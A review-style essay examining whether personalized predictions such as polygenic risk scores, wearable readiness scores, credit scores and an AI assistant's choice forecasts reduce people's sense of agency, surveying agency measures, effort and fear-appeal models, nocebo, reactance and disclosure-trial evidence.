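# Does receiving personalized predictions erode people's sense of agency?

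## What is a sense of agency, and how do researchers measure it?

A personalized prediction is a statement about a named person's likely future, health, conduct or performance, based, or supposedly based, on data about them. Genetic testing firms, wearable device makers, credit bureaus, astrologers and AI developers supply such predictions. One worry is that people who keep hearing what will happen to them will come to feel that their actions matter little, and so will do less.

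Suppose Dana receives four forecasts in one week. A clinic gives her a polygenic risk score, which estimates disease risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Her score puts her among the tenth of people most likely to develop type 2 diabetes. Her watch shows a "readiness" score of 48 out of 100, an estimate of how well she will cope with exertion that day. Her bank shows her a credit score, which lenders use to judge how likely she is to repay a loan. Before she has chosen between two flats, an AI assistant shows her its guess about which one she will rent. These forecasts might make Dana feel less in charge of her health, training, money and choices. They might also lead her to walk less, train less, give up on her debts, or take a flat because the assistant named it. We need separate terms for the feeling and the behaviour because either could change without the other.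 For example, Dana could feel helpless and still carry on as before.

### Sense of agency and its neighbours

The sense of agency is the feeling that one causes one's own actions and, through them, their effects. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a paper on intentional action, illustrates it with a firing squad. One of the rifles conventionally holds a blank, so a soldier may doubt that his bullet hit the prisoner, but he will hardly doubt that he pulled the trigger. The paper distinguishes the feeling of agency, a low-level experience that need not be conscious, from the judgement of agency, a considered view about whether one caused something. Dana's forecasts bear mainly on the judgement, because a diabetes score does not interfere with the experience of performing an action such as walking.

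*The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) introduced a questionnaire that measures people's general sense of agency across situations. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else". Scores for feeling in control and feeling controlled correlated at only −0.39, so people who score low on the first do not always score high on the second.

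Locus of control is a person's belief about whether outcomes depend on themselves (internal) or on chance, fate and other people (external). The psychologist Julian Rotter published the idea and a test for it in 1966. Respondents read pairs of statements and pick the one in each pair that they agree with more. *Personal Relative Deprivation and Locus of Control* reproduces one pair, in which the internal statement is that people's misfortunes result from their own mistakes, and the external statement is that many misfortunes result from bad luck. The score is the number of external statements a person picks.

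Rotter's paired statements cover school, friendship and politics, and health researchers wanted a narrower measure. Kenneth Wallston and two colleagues published the Multidimensional Health Locus of Control scales in 1978. Wallston's *Multidimensional Health Locus of Control (MHLC) Scales* describes three sets of six statements, one each for internal control, chance and powerful other people. *Perceived Control*, Thompson and Schlehofer's guide for the US National Cancer Institute, quotes an internal item, "If I take the right actions, I can stay healthy", and part of a chance item, "if I am going to get sick, I will get sick".

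Locus of control appears to be quite different from a sense of agency. Tapal and colleagues gave scales for both to 408 Israeli adults and found that external locus of control correlated with the two halves of their agency scale at −0.35 and 0.33. The measures therefore share only about an eighth of their variance. Dana, for example, can feel fully in control of her morning run and still expect luck to decide whether she falls ill.

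Perceived control is narrower again. It is a person's belief that they can influence one particular outcome, such as their weight or their mood. A sample item in Thompson and Schlehofer's guide is "Being the right weight is largely a matter of good fortune", where agreement indicates low control. (The item comes from a "Weight Locus of Control" scale. Names in this field are a poor guide to contents.)

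Two further beliefs make up much of what people mean when they say they can or cannot do something about a problem. Self-efficacy is confidence that one can carry out a given action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action will change the outcome. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* measured both for a single behaviour, an hour of moderate to vigorous physical activity a day. For self-efficacy, teenagers rated how confident they were that they could manage it over the next seven days. For response efficacy, they rated whether such activity "works in preventing heart disease". People can easily be sure of one and not the other. Dana might doubt that walking helps after learning that she has a high genetic risk, or doubt that she can manage the walk after seeing a readiness score of 48.

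Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever one does. Researchers measure it somewhat inconsistently. *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish* (Esparza, Wiebe and Quiñones, 2014) reports 51 scales that researchers said they used to measure fatalism, including Rotter's. When Esparza analysed 239 items from 29 of the scales, they fell into five clusters (fatalism proper, helplessness, internal control, luck and divine control), and 108 items fitted none of them. In the new scale developed from this work, a typical item for fatalism proper states that if something bad is coming, "it will happen no matter what I do". Among the Texas students who completed the new scale, fatalism correlated at 0.41 with helplessness but at only −0.15 with belief in internal control, so a fair number of them must have believed both that outcomes are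 fixed and that effort makes a difference. A finding that a forecast "raised fatalism" is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the items used.

The version that matters most for genetic tests is called "genetic fatalism". In *Advancing the communication of genetic risk for cardiometabolic diseases*, Law, Sultan and colleagues (2023) describe it as the idea that people who see a genetic cause behind a threat will believe they have less control over it and expect their own efforts to fail.

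Some of these beliefs are fairly stable traits. Tapal and colleagues retested 91 people after two months and found correlations of 0.78 and 0.74 for the two halves of the agency scale. *Stability of, and Associations Between, Parent and Child Locus of Control Expectancies* (Nowicki, Iles-Caven and colleagues, 2018) followed British parents from before a child's birth until the child was grown, and found that the parents' locus of control scores correlated at about 0.50 over time. That leaves room for considerable change, but the change seems to require more than a letter from a clinic. *Events associated with stability and change in adult locus of control orientation* (Nowicki, Ellis and colleagues, 2018) linked it to stresses in marriages, friendships, families and finances over six years. The stability of fatalism is less clear. Scores on Esparza's scale correlated at 0.71 over one week,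 but over such a short period most of the inconsistency is probably measurement error.

Perceived control, self-efficacy and response efficacy each concern one outcome or action, so a single message could plausibly shift them. Rotter's scale measures a general trait, so Dana's score would probably be the same before and after her genetic result, even if the result had greatly weakened her belief that she could do anything about diabetes. The trait may still matter, because Rotter held that it guides people most in new or ambiguous situations and less as they gain experience, and a first genetic result is an especially new and ambiguous kind of health information.

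### Laboratory measures of agency

Psychologists who study agency from moment to moment can ask people about it. The Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which Polito and colleagues designed for research on hypnosis, has ten statements about what the participant has just done. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, a virtual-reality study, prints a general version with items such as "I chose how to respond".

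Intentional binding measures the sense of agency without asking participants about it. *Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras in 2002, and *Decoding time from space* describes the procedure. A participant watches a pointer rotate on a dial. In the baseline condition, she presses a key or hears a tone and reports where the pointer was at that moment. In the main condition, her keypress produces a tone about 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of one of the two events. Most people place the keypress later than they did at baseline and the tone earlier. If the keypress shifts by 15 milliseconds and the tone by 45, for example, the gap she perceives shrinks from 250 milliseconds to 190. Researchers interpret a larger shrinkage as a stronger sense of agency.

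Researchers disagree about whether binding measures the sense of agency. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) treats it as a robust implicit measure. But *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites experiments in which binding appeared wherever a cause and an effect were linked, even with intention held constant, which suggests that the clock task picks up beliefs about causation. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* calls the relationship between binding and agency unsettled. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding falls as people learn a task, although better performance generally goes with a stronger self-reported sense of agency. Tapal and colleagues note that, in earlier work, agency ratings and binding in the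 same task mostly did not correlate.

Villa and colleagues propose brain activity in two frequency bands as an alternative, continuous measure of agency. They compared 27 people playing a card game with and without what the players believed was AI assistance, and found that activity in these bands differed. Attention or effort might also produce such differences. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, mentions doubts about whether implicit measures predict anything that matters to users, and relies on a six-item questionnaire.

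We would learn little from these instruments about whether Dana will exercise next month, even if binding were a perfect index of agency. The tone follows the keypress within a quarter of a second every time, but diabetes may follow inactivity after twenty years or never, and Dana has only one life in which to observe the connection. A forecast could damage her belief that exercise affects her risk of diabetes, and she could lose that belief entirely while her experience of pressing keys stays normal.

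### Feeling in control, acting, and having control

Questionnaires about health or money come closer, but they too measure only what a person believes. This report distinguishes felt control, behaviour and real control. Felt control refers to the beliefs described above. Behaviour is what the person does, and passivity means that people act, choose or judge for themselves less than they would have without the prediction. Real control is how much the person's actions could change the outcome.

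Felt control, behaviour and actual control can each change without the others. Dana reads her diabetes score and concludes that nothing she does will matter, but she still walks the dog three miles a day. Her felt control has fallen, while her actual control over her risk is unchanged. On another morning she sees her readiness score and skips her run, though she believes as firmly as ever that she could have run and that running does her good. Only her behaviour has changed. If her bank then raises the credit score it requires for a mortgage to a level she cannot reach before the flat is sold, and does not tell her, she loses actual control over whether she can get the mortgage in time, but she still feels confident and pays her bills on time.

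People's sense of control can be only loosely related to their behaviour, as the INFORM trial, a British experiment on heart-disease risk information, shows. In *The associations between the response efficacy and objective and subjective change*, Wou, Silarova and colleagues (2018) measured response efficacy, here belief in the value of exercise, in 953 blood donors at the start and after twelve weeks. Donors whose belief had grown were no more likely to have become more active, as measured by either self-report or wrist accelerometers. The donors already believed in exercise (the median score was 12 out of a possible 15), so there may have been too little room for change to reveal a link. Still, Law and colleagues, synthesising 189 publications, also conclude that higher perceived control does not necessarily lead to preventive behaviour. They partly blame the habit of treating patients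 as isolated individuals who will follow advice once they hear it, when families and social circumstances shape both how people understand a risk and what they can do about it.

A drop in felt control can be a useful correction. If Dana believed she could rule out diabetes by willpower, a result that weakened this belief would make it more accurate. Thompson and Schlehofer describe two scales by Zuckerman and colleagues that measure realistic and unrealistic control separately. One item on the unrealistic scale begins "There is no such thing as misfortune". People with a stronger sense of realistic control reported less risky sexual behaviour, while people with a stronger sense of unrealistic control reported more. Researchers who measure only felt control therefore cannot tell whether a drop is a harmful loss of confidence or a useful correction.

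### Disclosure trials and sham feedback

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether a prediction caused any of this. In a disclosure trial, they randomly assign people to receive their real result immediately, later, or not at all. INFORM, for example, had four groups: no advice or risk information; online lifestyle advice; the advice plus a heart-risk estimate from ordinary clinical measurements; and all of that plus genetic risk. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of adding the clinical estimate, and comparing the third and fourth shows the effect of adding genetic risk.

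A disclosure trial randomly assigns people to receive their real results or not, with any counselling that accompanies them, and can run for months or years. Because the trial doesn't randomize the results themselves, comparisons between high and low scorers are harder to interpret. Someone with a high diabetes risk score may also have diabetic parents and a lifetime of warnings, and that family history may explain why they behave differently from a low scorer. The clean comparison is between high-risk people who learn their result and similar people who do not. In *Motivation in the age of genomics* (2013), Webster, Beal and Brothers found only four studies with data that allowed this comparison directly. Averaging over everyone who received a result can also hide effects, because discouragement among high scorers and relief among low scorers can cancel out.

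Sham feedback removes the confounding by giving participants an invented, randomly assigned score that they believe is their own. The "high-risk" and "low-risk" groups then have, on average, the same genes, parents and habits, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the message. Researchers have to reveal the deception, usually soon, so they can observe what people believe or do that day but hardly what they do months later. They also cannot ethically tell people that they face a grave disease when they do not. And because an invented score is unrelated to a participant's actual prospects, it cannot provide information about how much control they really have.

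Results from both designs usually include an effect size and a 95% confidence interval. The effect size, often written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A one-point difference on a scale with a standard deviation of two gives *d* = 0.5, which is a medium effect by the usual convention (0.2 is small, 0.8 large). A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Small trials produce wide intervals. Webster and colleagues list a 2008 smoking trial by Sanderson that compared 20 people told they had a high genetic risk with 18 given no genetic information. The odds of quitting were 1.40 times as high in the informed group, but the interval ran from 0.35 to 5.57, so the result is compatible with a large decrease in the odds of quitting, a large increase, or no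 effect.

Another difficulty is that products often mix predictions with feedback and advice. A prediction is about what will happen, feedback describes what already has, and advice recommends what to do. INFORM's designers deliberately kept advice separate from risk information, but commercial products seldom do. Dana's watch may report that she slept five hours (feedback), score her readiness for the day (prediction) and suggest a rest (advice), all on one screen. Her credit score is a forecast that lenders use, but she may well read it as a grade for past conduct. If she stays at home after looking at the watch, the forecast may have reduced her confidence, she may have noticed that she was tired, or she may have followed the suggestion. Of her four messages, only the AI assistant's guess about the flat is purely a prediction.

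## How could a prediction make people try less, or harder?

Researchers disagree about how a prediction should affect people's effort. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) describes three rival expectations about DNA results. The results might motivate people more than other risk information because they are more personal. They might discourage people because genetic diseases are seen as less controllable. Or they might do little, because beliefs about risk have only a small influence on behaviour. A simple model of effort helps to show when each expectation would hold.

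### When effort is worth making

Suppose a person believes that a bad outcome has probability p0 if she does nothing and p1 if she acts, and let B be the value she places on avoiding it. Acting is worthwhile when

B × (p0 − p1) > the cost of acting

A forecast usually supplies something like p0. The decision depends on the gap between p0 and p1, which the forecast may leave out altogether.

The numbers below are made up for illustration. Dana values avoiding diabetes at 100 units and puts the burden of regular exercise at 6.

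| What Dana believes | p0 | p1 | Gain in percentage points | Worth a cost of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling risk, which exercise halves | 20% | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| High risk, which exercise halves | 40% | 20% | 20 | Yes |
| High risk that is "in the genes" | 40% | 38% | 2 | No |
| Low risk, which exercise halves | 10% | 5% | 5 | No |

The same 40% forecast can encourage Dana to exercise or discourage her, depending on what she believes about p1. In these terms, fatalism is the belief that p0 and p1 are equal or nearly equal.

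Dana stops exercising in both of the last two rows, but for different reasons. In the "genes" row she has lost her belief that exercise works, while in the low-risk row she believes in it as firmly as ever but has concluded that there is less risk to halve. Doing less after a low-risk result may therefore be sensible as far as diabetes goes, though exercise has other benefits, and her behaviour alone doesn't show whether she has become fatalistic. Low self-efficacy would also lead her to stop. If Dana gives herself only an even chance of keeping up the routine, her expected gain in the first row drops from 10 points to 5, which is less than the effort, equivalent to losing 6 points whether or not she keeps it up.

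Unchanged behaviour is just as ambiguous. Law and colleagues object that when people don't change their behaviour after a genetic result, researchers commonly attribute this to a feeling that the disease is uncontrollable. The result may instead have failed to change people's view of their risk (p0 in the model), which they had already formed from relatives and experience.

The four parts of the inequality correspond closely to those of the health belief model, an old and widely used account of why people take precautions. Webster and colleagues list the model's parts as perceived susceptibility (p0), severity (B), benefits (the gap) and barriers (the cost). They cite a meta-analysis by Carpenter in which benefits and barriers predicted behaviour best, while susceptibility and severity contributed little or nothing. If that is right, a forecast that changes only p0 should have little effect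 on behaviour in either direction. The ranking is tentative because studies of the model have measured its parts inconsistently.

People can also reason correctly and still take less care as a risk rises. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) shows how this could happen with HIV. Suppose a man has had unprotected sex four times since his last negative test and is deciding about a fifth. Abstaining helps him only if he escaped infection the first four times and would be infected on the fifth. If each act carries a risk x, the probability of that is x(1 − x)⁴. Abstaining therefore lowers his chance of infection by about 8 points at a risk of 20% per act, and by 3 points at 50%. At 80% it lowers it by only about a tenth of a point, because he is almost certainly infected already. Kerwin puts the tipping point for four acts at 22%, above which a higher risk per act gives him less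 reason to abstain.

Kerwin tested the idea in 70 villages in southern Malawi, where people typically believed that HIV spreads far more easily than it does. Adults in half of the villages, chosen at random, learned the true average risk, which is about 10% a year for someone having regular unprotected sex with an infected partner. Interviewers reached 1,292 of the 1,503 participants again one to four months later. Sexual activity had risen slightly on average in the informed villages, as expected when people learn that something is safer than they thought. But among the tenth of people with the highest initial estimates, it had fallen by nearly half, and more of them reported having an HIV test. The size of that drop is uncertain because the group included at most about 130 people. Still, the study is rare evidence of fatalism because Kerwin measured people's beliefs and then changed them,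 rather than inferring the beliefs from behaviour. The information was reassuring and concerned average risk, not each person's own. A personal forecast that overstated a risk could plausibly have the opposite effect and lead some people to stop trying to avoid it.

### Genes as fate

Someone who thinks her genes already determine the outcome is in much the same position as a villager who thinks he is already infected. The psychologists Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine call this way of thinking genetic essentialism. In *Essentially Biased* (2017), Heine, Dar-Nimrod and colleagues write that people everywhere tend to explain things by a hidden, unchanging essence that makes them what they are. When one researcher asked Mongolian herders about a boy born to a tribe supposedly able to cast curses but raised by a tribe that couldn't, they said he would have the power without knowing it. Heine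 and colleagues argue that genes are a natural stand-in for such essences because they too are internal, invisible and inherited. They cite a survey in which 76% of American adults wrongly believed that single genes directly control specific behaviours.

People's association of genes with fate seems to be partly automatic. In *Implicit Essentialism*, Gould and Heine (2012) found that people sorted concepts faster when the task paired genes with fate than when it separated them. This doesn't show that people believe their own efforts are useless, much less that they give up.

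The best-known behavioural evidence comes from an experiment in which Dar-Nimrod, Heine and two colleagues had students read an article about "obesity genes", one about how social networks relate to weight, or an unrelated one about corn. The students then ate cookies in what they thought was a taste test, and those who had read about genes ate roughly a third more than either of the other groups. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* reports that 162 students took part, and describes a companion study of 131 students in which those who attributed obesity to genes also tended to think that obese people cannot control their weight.

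Heine and colleagues interpret the extra cookies the students ate as a sign of fatalism, and the companion study makes that more plausible. But they are inferring a belief from behaviour, and the students might have used the article as an excuse without changing their minds about whether diet works. The students also learned nothing about their own genes, and what they ate in one sitting may not show how well they would keep to a diet.

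Genetic essentialism predicts that a 40% risk should discourage people more when it comes from a DNA test than from blood pressure and waist size. In the effort model, the word "genetic" pushes p1 up towards p0. For a few conditions, p1 really is close to p0. Hollands and colleagues left Huntington's disease out of their review because no known intervention reduces the risk. Someone who concludes that exercise will not prevent Huntington's is not mistaken, but it is a bias to assume the same about diabetes.

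### Threat without efficacy

Fear may make people try less even when the calculation favours trying. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain why frightening messages persuade people in some studies and backfire in others. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two appraisals. People first judge how likely and how severe the threat is, and if it seems slight, they do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. Tests were cheap and simple, but few Americans responded to official warnings in 1988 because they did not think the gas endangered them.

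If the threat seems serious, she then judges whether a remedy would work and whether she could carry it out. If she thinks she can avert the danger, she tries to control it, for instance by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Otherwise she controls her fear, and may put the matter out of her mind, deny it, or decide that someone is manipulating her. If the threat comes as a personal forecast, she may decline to look at it. She shifts from controlling the danger to controlling her fear when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point.

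Under the effort model, if Dana's risk rises from 20% to 40% and she still believes that exercise halves it, she ought to exercise more because her gain doubles. On Witte's account, a person with moderate confidence also tries harder as the threat grows, but gives up once it passes the critical point. A more alarming forecast could therefore make Dana exercise less even though she has more to gain from exercising.

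In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014) pooled experiments that had made people feel more at risk. On average, people's intentions to take precautions rose by *d* = 0.31 and their precautionary behaviour by 0.23. Where the experiments had also raised response efficacy (the belief that the precaution works) and self-efficacy (the belief that one can take it), the effects were 0.98 and 0.45. So feeling more at risk usually leads people to do slightly more, and considerably more when both of these beliefs also rise.

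Those figures overstate the effect of risk messages, however, because the analysis included only experiments that had succeeded in raising people's sense of risk. Many messages barely raise it. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a meta-analysis of vaccination studies without that restriction, found an average rise in perceived risk of only 0.16. The effect on intentions was 0.14, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.35, so it may well have been zero.

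A larger analysis, Bigsby and Albarracín's (2022) *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, fits Witte's model less well. It combined 158 comparisons between a frightening message and a milder one or none, with 19,736 participants. Messages stating that the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Reassuring people that they could manage the action made no significant difference. Sheeran and colleagues did find a benefit from self-efficacy, but they selected studies in which the belief itself had risen, and a reassuring sentence may not raise it. Witte's model also implies that messages should backfire if they cast doubt on the recommended action, for example by pointing out that people can catch HIV even while using a condom. On average, such messages still moved people towards the action, with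 an effect of 0.23.

This evidence isn't enough to reject the model. Only 17 comparisons involved such messages, and few studies in the whole analysis checked whether a message had changed what people believed about the remedy. People can also learn that condoms sometimes fail without concluding that nothing helps. And the messages were written for a general audience, so each reader could suppose that the danger applied to someone else. That is harder for Dana to do with a forecast about her. Still, the evidence does count against the assumption that alarming people without offering a remedy will normally make them passive.

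### Effects on the body

Some forecasts may act on symptoms and performance directly. A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from expecting one, and a nocebo effect is the reverse. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes a review of 37 experiments with healthy people, in which negative expectations increased pain. The pooled effect, on a scale close to *d*, was 0.63 with verbal suggestion alone and 0.71 with added conditioning, in which participants learn from experience to associate a treatment with pain. Both effects are fairly large. Negative expectations may also have stronger effects than positive ones. *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference in a study of pain in healthy volunteers.

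Dana's readiness score of 48 could make her usual run feel harder. She sets out, her legs feel heavy, and she turns back. Her beliefs about running have not changed, but if the run now feels like 11 units of effort instead of 6, a 10-point gain no longer justifies it.

Results on pain may not extend to fitness scores or disease forecasts. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a systematic review of experiments, found that the effects were neither universal nor consistent. Men starting the drug silodosin reported reduced semen volume more often if someone had warned them about sexual side effects. But psychiatric outpatients given detailed information about side effects reported a lower overall burden of them, and fewer stopped their treatment. The review concludes that the effect of information depends on context, reassurance and what people already believe.

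### Reactance

People sometimes respond to a forecast by defying it. Reactance, a concept the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels has been threatened or taken away. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* traces it to a desire for autonomy and independence. Reactance is stronger when the freedom is more important and the threat seems greater, according to the summary in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024).

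By that account, Dana's diabetes score should provoke little reactance, because it takes away no freedom she wants to keep. Advice attached to the score might provoke more. Of her four forecasts, the AI assistant's guess about which flat she will rent is the most likely to provoke it, because she regards that choice as her own. Wording also appears to matter. In a study reported in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, consumers felt less threatened when their choices were described as "consistent" than as "predictable", although the two words mean nearly the same thing in this context.

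Reactance leads people to act against a forecast, so it can increase or reduce effort. A student who hears that he will fail may work harder to prove the forecaster wrong, and one who hears that he is certain to pass may rebel by not revising. Neither student is passive in the ordinary sense, but neither is fully independent of the forecast. If Dana preferred the first flat and rents the second only to prove the assistant wrong, its guess has still determined where she lives.

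### Self-fulfilling predictions

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a false rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Machine-learning researchers now study a formal version called performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data the model is supposed to predict.

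A prediction about a person can come true because of how she responds to it. If Dana is told she is likely to develop diabetes, decides it is in her genes and stops exercising, her risk goes up. She might also rent the flat the assistant predicted she would choose because she takes the prediction as evidence of what she will do anyway. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) examines this kind of reasoning. A prediction can also come true because other people act on it, even if Dana does nothing differently. If a lender sees her poor credit score and charges her a higher rate, she becomes more likely to default, however careful she is.

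Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, showed people badly wrong scores predicting their behaviour, and their behaviour moved towards the scores. The results were consistent with anchoring, in which people stay close to a number they have just seen, and with "moral wiggle room", in which people use an available excuse to behave less well. Neither explanation involves helplessness, so people can fulfil a forecast while feeling entirely in control.

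A forecast can also change behaviour in a way that makes it wrong. Suppose Dana's app reports a 10% risk of diabetes, assuming that she keeps exercising, and that her risk would be 20% if she stopped. If she knows that exercise halves her risk but reads the 10% as her risk without it, she will think exercise lowers her risk by 5 percentage points rather than 10. If she then stops because the benefit seems too small, her risk doubles. The low-risk row of the earlier table shows the same behaviour as a sensible update, but here it is a mistake caused by an ambiguous number.

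| Mechanism | Direction of effect | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible updating | Usually more effort after a high-risk forecast and less after a low-risk one | Perceived risk changes while belief in the remedy stays the same |
| Genetic essentialism | Less effort after a high genetic risk | The same figure weakens belief in the remedy more when people think it comes from DNA |
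| Threat without efficacy | Less effort after an alarming forecast | Fear and avoidance rise as effort falls, and effort recovers once people learn of a remedy they can manage |
| Placebo and nocebo effects | Symptoms and performance shift towards the forecast | An invented forecast changes how people feel or perform at a fixed workload |
| Reactance | Away from the forecast, whatever it was | People resent the forecast and reverse a choice they had been about to make |
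| Self-fulfilling prediction | Towards the forecast | A forecast comes true more often when people see it, or others act on it, than when it stays sealed |

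## Do people become fatalistic after learning their real genetic risk?

Supporters of genetic testing have long hoped that DNA results would lead people to take better care of themselves. *Polygenic risk scores in clinical applications*, a review from July 2026, still lists healthier behaviour as a potential benefit of giving people their scores. It also notes that many people wrongly believe genetic predictions can't change. Because of this misconception, other researchers expected DNA results to discourage people.

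Disclosure trials give little support to either expectation, at least as far as behaviour goes. Far fewer researchers have asked people with a real result whether they feel less in control. Collins, Wright and Marteau gathered the studies that had done so in a 2011 systematic review of perceived control, and found no good evidence that genetic results reduced it. Godino, van Sluijs and colleagues (2016), in *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, cite that review among the evidence that people who take genetic tests seldom come to psychological harm. (Marteau is an author of both.)

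### What people do with a result

The 2016 review by Hollands and colleagues covered 18 trials in which adults learned their genetic risk of a disease they could do something about. Smokers who learned their risk quit at about the same rate as those who did not (odds ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.63 to 1.35). Physical activity hardly differed (*d* = −0.03, −0.13 to 0.08). Diet may have improved slightly (*d* = 0.12, with an interval that just reached zero). The few trials that measured depression, anxiety or motivation to change found no effect.

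Many of these trials were weak. Hollands and colleagues rated only four of the 18 at low risk of bias. In ten, the two groups differed in more than whether they received a DNA result. In one smoking trial with a medium-sized benefit, for example, the group given DNA results also received telephone counselling, so the benefit may have had little to do with the DNA results.

*Effects of polygenic risk score communication on health outcomes*, a meta-analysis from November 2025, covers more trials and a narrower subject. All 27 of its randomized trials compared people who received a polygenic risk score with people who did not. Most of the scores were for cancer, cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and 21 of the trials enrolled mainly healthy people. At least two trials measured each of 22 outcomes, so the results could be pooled, and none showed a statistically significant effect. The table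 shows some of these outcomes. The first six figures are on the same scale as *d*, and the last three are relative risks, where 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of receiving a score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
| Daily energy intake | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Alcohol consumption | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.06 |
| Perceived risk | −0.10 | −0.40 to 0.19 |
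| Worry | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.10 |
| Depression | −0.05 | −0.23 to 0.13 |
| Screening attendance | 1.12 | 0.77 to 1.61 |
| Statin use | 1.50 | 0.98 to 2.29 |
| Developing the disease | 0.95 | 0.32 to 2.79 |

The physical activity result is fairly precise. Its interval excludes an average fall of more than 0.13 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold for a small effect. If polygenic scores do make some people give up on exercise, either few people react this way or others exercise more and offset the drop. The estimate for developing the disease is too imprecise to be useful.

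Use of statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, came closest to a significant result. People who received a score were 50% more likely to use them, with an interval running from almost no difference to more than double. LDL cholesterol was also slightly lower in the informed groups, but not significantly. Both differences may be due to chance, and since a doctor has to prescribe statins, some of the difference in use could reflect how doctors reacted to the scores. But if the scores had made people fatalistic, we would expect statin use to be lower, not higher. The result also fits the effort model, because taking a pill takes much less effort than regular exercise, so a smaller benefit is enough to justify it.

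Reading only the abstracts of these trials would give a rosier impression. The reviewers assessed 26 abstracts, of which 15 made favourable claims about polygenic scores, but only five of those backed the claim with any statistically significant result. A further 69 outcomes appeared in just one trial each, and five of them were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, one would expect three or four to be significant by chance alone.

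The meta-analysis provides much less evidence about the sense of agency. Its abstract lists 18 of the 22 pooled outcomes, and none of those 18 is perceived control, self-efficacy or response efficacy. A null result for behaviour does not show that agency is unchanged, since people may keep exercising out of habit after they stop believing that it protects them.

### The Fenland diabetes trial

Godino and colleagues measured both behaviour and beliefs in 569 healthy middle-aged adults from the Fenland Study, a population health study in Cambridgeshire. All of them received written advice explaining that type 2 diabetes is preventable and encouraging exercise and a good diet. A third, chosen at random, received only this advice. Another third also received an estimate of their lifetime risk of diabetes based on 23 genetic variants. The rest received the advice and an estimate based on facts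 such as age, weight and family history. Both kinds of estimate included a percentage, a verbal label such as "above average", and a comparison with other people of the same age and sex.

Eight weeks later, the participants wore a combined heart-rate and movement monitor for six days and nights. Those given a genetic estimate used 0.85 kilojoules more per kilogram of body weight per day than those given only advice, but the difference was not significant (interval −2.07 to 3.77). The researchers equate 4.1 kilojoules per kilogram with 20 to 25 minutes of walking a day. By that conversion, the interval excludes an average drop of more than about 13 minutes of walking a day. The ordinary risk estimate made no significant difference either.

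The participants had also rated their beliefs straight after reading their results. Those with a genetic estimate were about as confident as the advice-only group that they could exercise, and about as convinced that exercise would help. But they rated their personal control over diabetes 0.29 points lower on a ten-point scale (interval −0.62 to 0.04), or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. People with the ordinary estimate did not score lower than the advice-only group. They scored 0.33 points higher than those with a genetic estimate, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

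This is the pattern that genetic essentialism predicts, with a slight loss of perceived control when the risk estimate comes from DNA and none when it comes from weight and family history. But the trial made 75 comparisons on secondary outcomes, so a few borderline results would be expected by chance. Godino and colleagues suspect that chance explains even some of their significant differences in beliefs. The published ratings of personal control were collected right after people read their results, so if the drop was real, it may have faded by eight weeks.

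The written advice may also have protected people from fatalism. Belief in the benefits of exercise rose in all three groups after they read it, presumably because it said that diabetes is preventable. So we can't tell from this trial how people would react to a genetic score without that message, which is how a testing company might deliver it.

### Alarming and reassuring results

The Fenland trial was also unlikely to produce much fatalism because most of its participants received good news. At the start they rated their risk of diabetes at about 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the genetic estimates averaged about 18%. Perceived risk fell among people who received an estimate, and was still lower than in the advice-only group eight weeks later. So the trial mostly tested whether reassurance makes people complacent, and there was no sign of this in their measured activity. Godino and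 colleagues also found no effect among people with high estimates, but they accept that a risk higher than people had expected might still influence behaviour.

*The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score* (Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger Finnish trial, in which 3,177 adults received their ten-year risks of diabetes and heart disease through an internet portal. Half were randomly assigned to receive risks calculated only from ordinary factors such as cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking, and the other half received risks that also took polygenic scores into account. On average 78 days later, the two groups reported almost the same physical activity (*d* = 0.03, interval −0.09 to 0.16), alcohol consumption, and fruit and vegetable intake. About 9% of each group had sought medical care because of their results. The effect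 of adding the polygenic score didn't differ significantly between people at low risk and people at higher risk.

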